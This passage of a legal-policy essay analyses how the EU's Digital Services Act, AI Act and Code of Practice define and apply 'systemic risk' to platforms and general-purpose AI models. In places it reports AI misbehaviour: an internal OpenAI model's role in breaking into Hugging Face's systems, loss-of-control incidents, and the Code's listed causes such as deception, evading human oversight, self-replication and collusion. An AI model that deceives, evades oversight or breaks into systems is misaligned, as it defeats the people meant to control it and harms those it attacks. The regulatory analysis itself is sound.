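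TikTok is a second, weaker example. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll broke the DSA because they could push people into "autopilot mode", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In November the Commission added a finding about "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos on topics such as sadness or body image. Article 34 does not use the words "addictive design", but Recital 83 mentions behavioural addiction, so the drafters foresaw at least part of this problem.

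The other advantage of the list is that it covers fundamental rights directly. If a platform's advertising system shows engineering jobs mainly to men, the platform must assess the effect on non-discrimination. Nobody has to show first that the effect disturbs a market or could cause an institution to fail. This is one reason Hacker and colleagues, who are critical of both laws, think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

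The campaign groups Liberties and EPD suggest that the initial lack of predefined guidelines may have helped uncover issues that a rigid structure would have missed. But they now want the Commission to set a consistent framework, so that outsiders can compare platforms' reports.

### Who chooses the risks

The legal scholar Rachel Griffin has made the most developed criticism of the list. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes its topics as broad and ambiguous enough to cover a huge range of policy issues. There is still a strong consensus that disinformation is one of the main systemic risks, although the word does not appear in Article 34(1). Griffin traces that consensus to years of research and discussion among experts rather than to the text. On this view, deciding what counts as a systemic risk is a political choice that regulators, platforms, campaigners and experts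 compete to make, although the law's risk-management vocabulary can make it look technical.

Kaesling and Wolf, as summarised by Hacker and colleagues, use sustainability to show how hard it is to separate a systemic risk in the DSA sense from a local or isolated harm. Environmental damage is not on the DSA's list of systemic risks. If a platform's adverts encourage people to buy clothes that they throw away after a month, someone has to decide whether that is a systemic risk of the platform or just a consequence of shopping. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario add that computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model such a risk competently and still reach incompatible results. Neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between those results.

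In practice, platforms first decide which risks to assess. In the first reports, released in late 2024, Meta divided the list into seven risks and added an eighth category, "deceptive and misleading" (Bernard, 2024, *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*). These choices were fairly harmless, and the added category went beyond the minimum. X's choices were more serious. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access, and in one report it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

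In 2025, the Commission and national regulators published the first official overview of systemic risks. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* notes that the overview also relied on data from the platforms and judged their management of the risks to be generally effective. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the regulators need to examine the platforms' risk assessments critically and draw on independent research.

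Enforcement partly answers this criticism. The Commission faulted both TikTok and Meta for inadequate assessments and weak measures, so a platform cannot safely play down a risk in its assessment. Under Article 40, vetted researchers can also request platforms' data to study systemic risks, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. But enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam adverts. Stronger enforcement also answers only half of Griffin's objection, because it moves the choice from the platforms to the Commission.

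Griffin seems right that the law leaves the choice of risks to whoever applies it. But a definition might not solve the problem, since the EU's financial statute defines systemic risk and does so very loosely. Common criteria for judging severity, and reports that outsiders can compare, would probably constrain platforms more than adding a definition to Article 34.

### How the wording differs from the AI Act's

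The DSA and the AI Act both cover harms to public health, public security and fundamental rights. The DSA refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects", and the AI Act to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A reader who compared only this wording might conclude that the laws share a concept of systemic risk.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market and to be linked to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but the DSA requires neither. Under the DSA, an old, simple recommender system can create a systemic risk if it belongs to a very large platform, and harm to an election counts whether or not it affects the EU market. Hacker and colleagues find it surprising that only the AI Act requires a market impact, because both laws rest on the same treaty article, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal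 market.

The laws also differ on how harm spreads. Hacker and colleagues call systemic risk under the DSA horizontal, because content such as a viral deepfake passes among users. They call it vertical under the AI Act, because a model's faults pass down into the products that other companies build on it, as when hundreds of apps inherit a security flaw from one model.

### When a chatbot is part of a platform

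Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses it for a chatbot on its own very large social network. The AI Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the DSA requires the company to assess the risks of the network and its related systems, so the company could end up assessing the same chatbot under both laws.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, if a company builds a model into a very large platform or search engine that already has to manage risks under the DSA, the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption does not apply if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models". A model's ability to help someone design a biological weapon could be such a risk, although a lawyer might argue that the DSA covers it under public security.

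The weak point is the word "identified", because risks are identified only if somebody looks for them. X did not assess Grok in its DSA reports, so a presumption that relied on those reports would have treated Grok's risks as managed even though X had not examined them there. Hacker and colleagues therefore argue for a combined assessment of how the platform changes the model's risks and how the model changes the platform's. Microsoft, for instance, would have to examine both the model's safety and how Bing's chatbot changes the way people find information.

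The AI Omnibus settles who supervises such combinations. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. In the final text from the Council of the European Union, the new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office the only supervisor under the AI Act for AI systems that are, or form part of, a designated very large platform or search engine. Its authority covers the providers of those systems, and deployers only if they belong to the same corporate group. National authorities supervise other deployers. The Commission already had sole responsibility for general-purpose models, and its DSA staff still supervise the platform itself.

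Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the DSA's assessment, mitigation and audit duties are the "first point of entry", and the AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The staff who enforce the DSA may ask for the AI Office's opinion. However, either side needs the company's agreement to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other, which could keep useful evidence from people working in the same institution. The recital justifies central supervision by the platforms' reach and their potential for "complex and large societal harms". This is much closer to the DSA sense of systemic risk than to the AI Act's focus on advanced capabilities.

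### Grok and ChatGPT in December 2026

The Grok investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, and the Commission appears not to have published preliminary findings. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before launching them. X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers and later announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothes. A Commission official said these steps did not remove the broader concerns, according to BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

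X did not assess Grok, but it should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", as Vergnolle concluded after examining the legal and technical links between them.

OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT may depend on whether the chat function counts as a "related system" of its search engine. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations with the chatbot involve no web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note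 that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they see a case for treating the chat function as a related system. In that case, OpenAI must assess what ChatGPT tells a distressed teenager who asks for advice without triggering a search, whereas it may not have to if Stan is right.

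## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk, though the definition was added late. The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models and no category for those with systemic risk. The political agreement of 8 December 2023 included both.

### How the term entered the text

The 2021 proposal regulated AI based on its use. Companies that supplied "pre-trained models" only had to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the firms that built systems on them. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models trained for one task, such as sorting images.

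National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, which a different country chairs every six months, and their position on general-purpose AI changed with the chair. Slovenia's draft of November 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, while France's 2022 draft gave it a separate title in the Act. When the Czech Republic was chair, the Council agreed to extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI and settle the details later. A provider could have avoided those duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use. The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched.

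The European Parliament was slower and so had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 covered every "foundation model", the usual name at the time for what the Act now calls a general-purpose AI model. It would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The Act's definition of systemic risk keeps much of that list but omits the environment.

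In the autumn of 2023, Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed a separate tier with stricter rules for the most powerful, or "high-impact", foundation models (Verfassungsblog, 2023). France and Germany wanted the law to address the risks of AI systems rather than models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. The talks stalled on 10 November. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that asked for a code of conduct instead of binding rules (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that this text became the basis for further talks.

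"Systemic risk" seems to have replaced "high-impact" as the name of the upper tier in those last weeks. On 7 December, a speaker at a German press briefing by the Science Media Center (2023) still used both names for the same group of models. Kutterer traces the new category to the Commission's text and to proposals from the Spanish presidency. The Commission's text was not public, so it is unclear whether the Commission or the presidency chose the term. "High-impact" stayed in the law as a description of capabilities, which probably explains why the definition now refers to impact twice.

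The term "systemic risk" also fits the Act's design, which Kutterer notes follows the DSA in placing basic duties on everyone it covers and heavier ones on a few. Kutterer suspects that the result reflects the rush to finish the Act, the loud public debate about existential risk from AI, and the DSA's example.

### The definition, clause by clause

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. This definition compares models' capabilities rather than measuring their impact, so the most advanced model meets it even if it is harmless. A model that met it in 2024 may no longer meet it in 2026, even if neither the model nor its uses have changed. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".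 They add that if progress levelled off, it would become unclear which models counted as the most advanced.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach alone. It can also come from harm that has already happened or is "reasonably foreseeable", whether to fundamental rights, to public health or security, to safety, or to society as a whole.

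The Act does not set a level at which an impact becomes significant. Kutterer finds a possible approach in a 2023 study of Russian disinformation, which the Commission published for the DSA. In that study, the more dangerous a piece of content was, the fewer viewers it needed to reach a systemic level. By the same logic, a model that could help build a weapon might have a significant impact with a few hundred users, while one that gave slightly wrong medical advice might need millions. Kutterer warns that the method does not transfer directly, because a model's answers are not public in the way platform posts are.

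Finally, the definition requires that the risk or its effects "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the provider of a model through the firms that build products on it to the organisations that use those products. If 2,000 firms build customer-service tools on a model that leaks personal data, all of the tools may leak it too. This is common exposure, because each tool gets the flaw from the shared model and not from another tool.

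The clause fits weapons risks less well. Someone can get dangerous instructions directly from the provider's own chatbot, without a chain of other companies, and the victims are not part of such a chain either. The clause covers this case only if it refers to the spread of the dangerous capability, which every product built on the model may inherit. The European Commission does not seem to read the clause strictly, since it describes systemic risks simply as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

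The AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not require a system to break down. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) contrasts this with finance, where the risk comes from failures within a network of institutions and markets. The Act also covers harm that arises when a model interacts with society. In this respect it is closer to a 2003 OECD report, which Carey cites, that applied "systemic risk" to threats to health services, transport, telecommunications and other critical systems.

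### From 10^25 operations to extra duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter the category in two ways. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. A model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the first group. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

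The rule of thumb for compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives a feel for where the line falls. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

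That is nearly four times the threshold. The law counts cumulative compute, so the smaller model could still exceed the threshold if its provider trained it on another nine trillion tokens, which would bring the total to just over 10^25.

According to Kutterer, negotiators discussed training compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations. The lowest would have covered a model with one billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens, while the highest would have excluded even the model with 405 billion parameters. A prominent paper of July 2023 had given 10^26 as an example of a level at which a model might have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Kutterer objects that it is unclear whether dangerous capabilities and high-impact capabilities are the same, or how the lower number relates to either.

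Kutterer also expected the threshold to "decay over time", because small models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25 FLOP. As the best models improve, more models will exceed this number yet remain well behind them, so the fixed threshold fits poorly with the relative definition in Article 3(64).

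For designations, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins such as estimated cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
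- impact on the internal market through reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- the number of registered end-users, with no threshold

Five of the criteria describe the model and two describe its reach. None measures whether the model has harmed anyone or how the systems that use it are connected. The criteria cover little of the contagion that concerns bank supervisors, although the number of business users is a crude measure of common exposure.

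A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it (European Commission's *Article 52*). A company that has planned a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP knows before the run ends that its model will meet the condition. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

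The extra duties are in Article 55. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page has the full text, under which the provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
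- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The Act therefore uses "systemic risk" both to identify the models that carry extra duties and to name what their providers must then look for. In the DSA, the number of users determines which services carry extra duties, and Article 34 lists the risks their providers must look for.

### Whether high capability is enough

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model programs as well as any other, but its safeguards prevent anyone from getting harmful help from it. Under Article 51(1), it still seems to count as having systemic risk, because a model "shall be classified" that way if it meets "any of the following conditions", and one of them is having high-impact capabilities.

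Hacker and colleagues disagree, using much the same example. They argue that to count as systemically risky, a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, every leading model would count, regardless of what harm it could do.

Article 52(2) of the AI Act supports a distinction between a model's capability and its systemic risk. It lets a provider argue that its model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risks even though it meets the capability condition.

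But the procedure favours the Commission. The provider has to present "sufficiently substantiated" arguments with its notification, and if the Commission rejects them, the model keeps the systemic-risk label. The Commission's guidelines seem to narrow the right to contest the label further. According to the summary in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that contests the presumption must base its case on the model's capabilities. A provider with excellent safeguards might then lose, because safeguards restrain what a model does without making it less capable, while one that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a disappointing model would have a better chance.

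Hacker and colleagues have the better reading of the law, but it may rarely change the outcome, because a highly capable model is treated as posing systemic risk unless its provider can prove otherwise. Kutterer traces this rebuttal to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets large technology firms argue that they are not "gatekeepers". The DSA has no such rebuttal, so a platform that objects to its designation has to go to court. Kutterer explains that lawmakers gave AI providers this option because they knew little about which risks were unique to such capable models.

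Carey objects that the Act divides AI systems into several levels of risk with different duties, but treats a general-purpose model as either having systemic risk or not. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is not presumed to have systemic risk, while one trained with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP is subject to all the duties in Article 55 unless its provider obtains an exception. Every numerical threshold has this defect, but it matters more here because compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do.

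### Three readings of "specific"

The requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities narrows the definition the most. Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read this requirement.

On the narrowest reading, the whole category of risk must be new. Help with cyberattacks, for example, would count only if less advanced models gave no such help. Very few risks would qualify. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, released in 2023, listed a dozen risks, including bias, disinformation, weapons and cybersecurity. Kutterer found that researchers had already identified most of them in smaller models. The new risk came from linking GPT-4 to other systems, which let it find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

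On a more moderate reading, a risk can be specific to the most advanced models if its probability or severity is much higher for them than for other models. Suppose an older model would enable one in 10,000 would-be attackers to make a biological weapon, and a new model would enable one in 1,000. The category of risk is the same, but the risk is ten times as high with the new model, so it qualifies as systemic. Now suppose that both models, when screening job applications, wrongly reject 8% of qualified women and 4% of qualified men. This discrimination could affect millions of people, but it would not be a systemic risk on this reading, because the new model is no worse than the older one.

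The broadest reading of the definition requires only that the most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, even if other models have it too. Writing fluent text would then be a high-impact capability, and discrimination and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) could be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad rule but conclude that the comparison of levels prevails. In paragraphs 34 and 35 of its 2025 guidelines, the Commission assumes that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models and do not include generic abilities such as producing text. Article 51 links those capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would be odd if nearly every model had them. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities, which suggests that they are a matter of degree.

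The comparison of levels is the most sensible of the three, but it has a strange consequence. If a cheap, widely available model became as useful to an attacker as the most advanced one, the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models and so would no longer count as systemic, even though more people would have access to a model that posed it. The Act also does not specify which less capable model to use as the baseline.

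The European Commission has not been entirely consistent about what makes a risk systemic. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk. It adds that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their "scaffolding", the software around them. This agrees with the Commission's power to designate a model for its "impact", but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that ties every systemic risk to the capabilities of the best models.

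### The Union market, and models that stay inside a company

"Union market" can be read narrowly to mean commerce. This reading has some support because the AI Act's legal basis is the internal market and its structure comes from product-safety law. However, a model that tends to describe an ethnic minority in degrading terms offends human dignity even if it has no measurable effect on trade.

Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider reading. They argue that the EU's market exists because of laws, including laws that protect fundamental rights, so serious damage to those rights damages the market too. The definition also refers to a market impact "due to" effects on fundamental rights. They concede that these words are not conclusive, because the market impact is still a separate element of the definition.

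The choice matters for models that a company uses but never sells. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Andrš (2026), OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the Act.

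Besides the exclusion for models still in research or prototyping, Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses. The exemption does not apply if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU (the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same two conditions). It also does not cover models with systemic risk. Whether the Act applies to an internal model can therefore depend on whether the model has systemic risk, which depends in turn on what counts as an impact on the Union market.

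On the commercial reading, the company could argue that a model without customers has no reach and therefore no impact on the market. This argument might work before a break-in at another firm, but it would be unconvincing afterwards because a break-in is plainly a commercial harm. On the wider reading, a foreseeable threat to public security in the EU would be enough. The clause about the value chain is another obstacle, because an internal model has no downstream customers. However, such a model may help build the models that the company sells next. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI that develops its own successors.

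The wider reading fits Recital 97 better. The recital keeps models with systemic risk within the law even when a company uses them only internally, and this rule would have little effect if a model could have systemic risk only once it had customers. Even so, a company could rely on the research exclusion, which is in Article 3(63) and not just in a recital.

### The mixture in Recital 110

Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risk that come from different traditions. The dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" and negative effects on democratic processes could have come from the DSA. Weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and models that copy themselves are the usual concerns of AI safety researchers. Bias that harms "individuals, communities or societies" is close to the societal sense of the term.

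The last risk on the recital's list is that one event "could lead to a chain reaction" that affects up to an entire city, "domain activity" or community. This example is the closest to contagion, though it doesn't involve banks or require harm to the wider economy. If a model error shut down a power grid and the outage then stopped trains and hospitals, the event would fit both this example and the older idea of systemic risk. A biased hiring tool would fit another part of the recital even if it caused no chain reaction.

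The recital attributes its longer list to "international approaches", which had identified these risks as needing attention. The list therefore records what people were worried about in 2023 and doesn't explain what the risks have in common. The recital's general statement that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach" combines the concern about capabilities behind the 10^25 threshold with the concern about reach behind the DSA's threshold of 45 million users.

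A lawyer can find support in Recital 110 for almost any meaning of "systemic risk". A risk of discrimination must still meet the definition in Article 3(65), but the recital's mention of discrimination makes it harder for a provider to claim that lawmakers meant only weapons and loss of control over AI.

### The case for a legal trigger

The best defence of the AI Act's sense of "systemic risk" is that it can trigger legal duties before anyone is harmed. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes this case by contrasting the Act's two main labels. A system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of its use. The model beneath it may already pose a systemic risk during training, if it develops abilities that could help it deceive people or get around safety measures. A law that applied only once a model had a specific use would come too late if someone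 had already stolen the model.

The AI Act applies at an earlier stage than the laws on platforms and finance. An AI company can estimate its training compute from its plans, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. By contrast, a platform acquires its heaviest duties under the DSA only once it has 45 million users, and a financial supervisor can map links between institutions only once they depend on one another.

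The duties also fall on the company best able to carry them out. A provider can test a model without its safeguards, examine its training data, retrain it or delay its release. A small firm that rents access to the model can do none of this, and 2,000 such firms would waste a lot of effort if each tested the same model separately. Kutterer similarly argues that the rules as a whole burden a few companies but benefit everyone who builds on their models.

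Google (2023) argued during the negotiations that any extra tier should depend on a model's tested performance, not on compute or the number of users. Performance is closer to what the law is meant to regulate, and Article 51 allows the Commission to use benchmarks. But nobody can test a finished model until training ends, and a company that does not want the systemic-risk label has a reason to choose easy tests. Compute is a worse measure, but it is available sooner and is harder to dispute.

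A more serious weakness is that the company best able to test a model also profits from releasing it. Carey argues that the Act leaves important decisions about what systemic risk includes to private companies, and uses the term as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do. Kierans and colleagues also worry that outsiders see too little of the companies' safety work, and want much fuller documentation. Unlike the DSA, Article 55 does not require a yearly independent audit. The case for an early trigger still holds, but the result depends heavily on how closely the AI Office checks the companies' work.

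### Is the wording too vague?

Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 paper by its research fellow Theodoros Karathanasis, who calls the definition ambiguous and its language partly redundant, citing mainly "high-impact" and "significant impact". He finds that the wording supports two interpretations of systemic risk, each with its own problems about where the risk comes from and how far it must affect the EU's market. He also asks whether providers will exploit this. A provider could, for instance, admit that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic", or argue that it fits none of the categories in the Code of Practice.

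Others have complained that the definition is circular. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls it "somewhat tautological", and Kutterer predicted that such wording would encourage providers to use their right of rebuttal.

The criticism that "high-impact" and "significant impact" are redundant is only partly fair, because the two phrases set different conditions. "High-impact" describes capabilities and has its own definition, which ranks models against one another, while "significant impact" describes the risk's effect on the market. A model could rank first in the world without posing any threat, and a model ranked fiftieth could do great damage. The real fault is the name "high-impact capabilities", since the definition in Article 3(64) contains no test of impact. Calling them "leading capabilities" would have avoided much of the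 confusion.

The Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities and defines those capabilities by comparing models, so the definition is not strictly circular. But the comparison does not involve harm, and therefore cannot help anyone decide which risks are systemic.

Vague wording gives a provider little help in escaping the systemic-risk label, because above 10^25 FLOP the provider must show that its model is an exception, and any doubt counts against it. Karathanasis's worry about providers exploiting vague wording is stronger once a model has the label, because the provider must then identify the "possible systemic risks" that Article 55 requires it to assess. A company that would rather not study discrimination can argue that its model discriminates no more than older ones do, and it might well be right under the reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues think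 prevails.

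## Which risks the Code of Practice makes providers manage

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess "possible systemic risks" but does not list them. The Code of Practice specifies four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic and sets out a procedure for identifying others. A signatory can conclude that a risk outside the four is not systemic, and then does not have to do the further work the Code requires for systemic risks.

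For each systemic risk a signatory identifies, the Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires the signatory to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the risk again. It must complete the whole process at least once before putting the model on the market. These steps do not apply to risks the signatory has not identified as systemic.

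### Appendix 1, step by step

Appendix 1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter begins with five types of risk taken from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they list possible risks. These include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment, concentration of power, and sexual images of children or of adults who did not consent. They also include risks to the welfare of animals and other non-humans, which the Act's definition does not mention. This part of the appendix is at least as broad as the DSA's list.

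The next part narrows the set of risks with three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, which restate the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The third characteristic settles a small grammatical ambiguity in Article 3(65), which can be read as requiring that either the risk or its impact be able to spread.

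Six "contributing characteristics" follow. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it:

- increases with the model's capabilities
- increases with the model's reach
- can materialise faster than anyone can respond
- can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions
- is hard or impossible to reverse
- lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm

The fourth contributing characteristic is close to contagion in the financial sense. A central banker would make it central to the definition of systemic risk, but in the Code it only helps show that a risk is systemic. A risk could apparently have all six contributing characteristics and still not be systemic if it lacked one of the three essential ones.

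The appendix then lists three groups of possible sources of systemic risk. The first group has 14 capabilities, such as finding ways to evade human oversight. The second has ten propensities, meaning things a model tends to do whether or not anyone wants it to. They include pursuing goals its developers did not intend, making up facts, colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that a person in the same position would have. The third group has 13 "affordances" and other circumstances, such as weak security or the number of people using the model.

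Discriminatory bias is also one of the ten propensities, so signatories should consider it as a possible cause of systemic risks. Its inclusion in that list does not make discrimination a systemic risk in its own right.

Finally, the appendix specifies the four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
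- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication and models that create or improve other AI on their own.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

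Three of these descriptions involve a comparison. For example, the Code refers to "significantly lowering the barriers" for attackers and to "significantly enhancing" the capability to persuade. These comparisons fit the reading of "specific" that requires a risk to be much greater with the most advanced models than with others. The description of loss of control does not include one.

A signatory must analyse each specified risk, even if the risk turns out to be small. It may find that its model gives practically no help with nuclear weapons and that the risk is acceptable, but it cannot skip the analysis by arguing about what "systemic" means.

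### How the list changed between drafts

The first draft, published in November 2024, had a longer mandatory list. COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) shows that the draft's "Taxonomy of systemic risks" section contained early versions of the current four risks, plus the automated use of models for AI research and large-scale discrimination. Chair AI Regulation also gives discrimination as an example from the taxonomy, along with cyber offences and loss of control.

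By the third draft, in March 2025, only the present four risks were mandatory. The drafters had moved discrimination to a second list of risks that providers could consider, together with other harms to fundamental rights. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs described their changes as refinements that kept the Code's objectives. But the change was more important than that suggests, because the choice of risks affected most of what the Code would require. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to models with systemic risk.

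The final version of July 2025 kept the four risks, but signatories must now also draw on the wider examples, including discrimination, when they list possible risks. They can still decide that none of these wider risks is systemic.

Automated AI research no longer has a separate entry. Loss of control now covers models that create or improve AI autonomously, and the ability to automate AI research is one of the 14 capabilities. Discrimination is not covered in the same way by any of the four risks. The closest reference is in the description of harmful manipulation, which includes exploiting people "based on protected characteristics", such as their ethnicity or disability. That covers a campaign to manipulate members of a minority, but not a hiring tool that discriminates against them.

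### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft angered some of the people who had written the Act. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of its two lead negotiators, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Spanish presidency of the Council, also signed the letter. They objected that the draft made it voluntary to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their view, a code of practice should not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed.

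The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, also opposed making these risks optional. In November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one of the group's lawyers, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, as one of its two co-chairs, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Hacker and colleagues see no clear reason to count discrimination as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, since many kinds of model can discriminate and cause widespread disruption. They are mainly criticizing the Act, but their argument also explains why a list limited to dangers from the most advanced models looks arbitrary to people who care most about rights.

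People who concentrate on extreme risks tend to argue that those risks are urgent, and have rarely argued that discrimination is unimportant. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code and wrote it for an imaginary company that wants to prevent catastrophes. Uuk summarises an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. They argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026 because new models had gained dangerous cyberattack abilities and AI systems had attacked European computer systems in loss-of-control incidents. They ask the EU to enforce the whole Code, so they do not oppose work on discrimination, but none of their reasons concerns it.

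The Act's definition of systemic risk also provides a legal argument for the short list. The word "specific" supports including risks such as biological weapons rather than biased hiring, because older software can produce biased hiring just as well. The drafters could not change the definition, but they could have applied it differently, as they did in the first draft.

Another argument is that other rules already deal with discrimination, though their protections are incomplete. The Code describes EU law as complementing it, and the AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. However, Uuk notes that the duty of certain deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights applies only from 2 December 2027. Checks by individual employers would also miss the effects of algorithmic monoculture.

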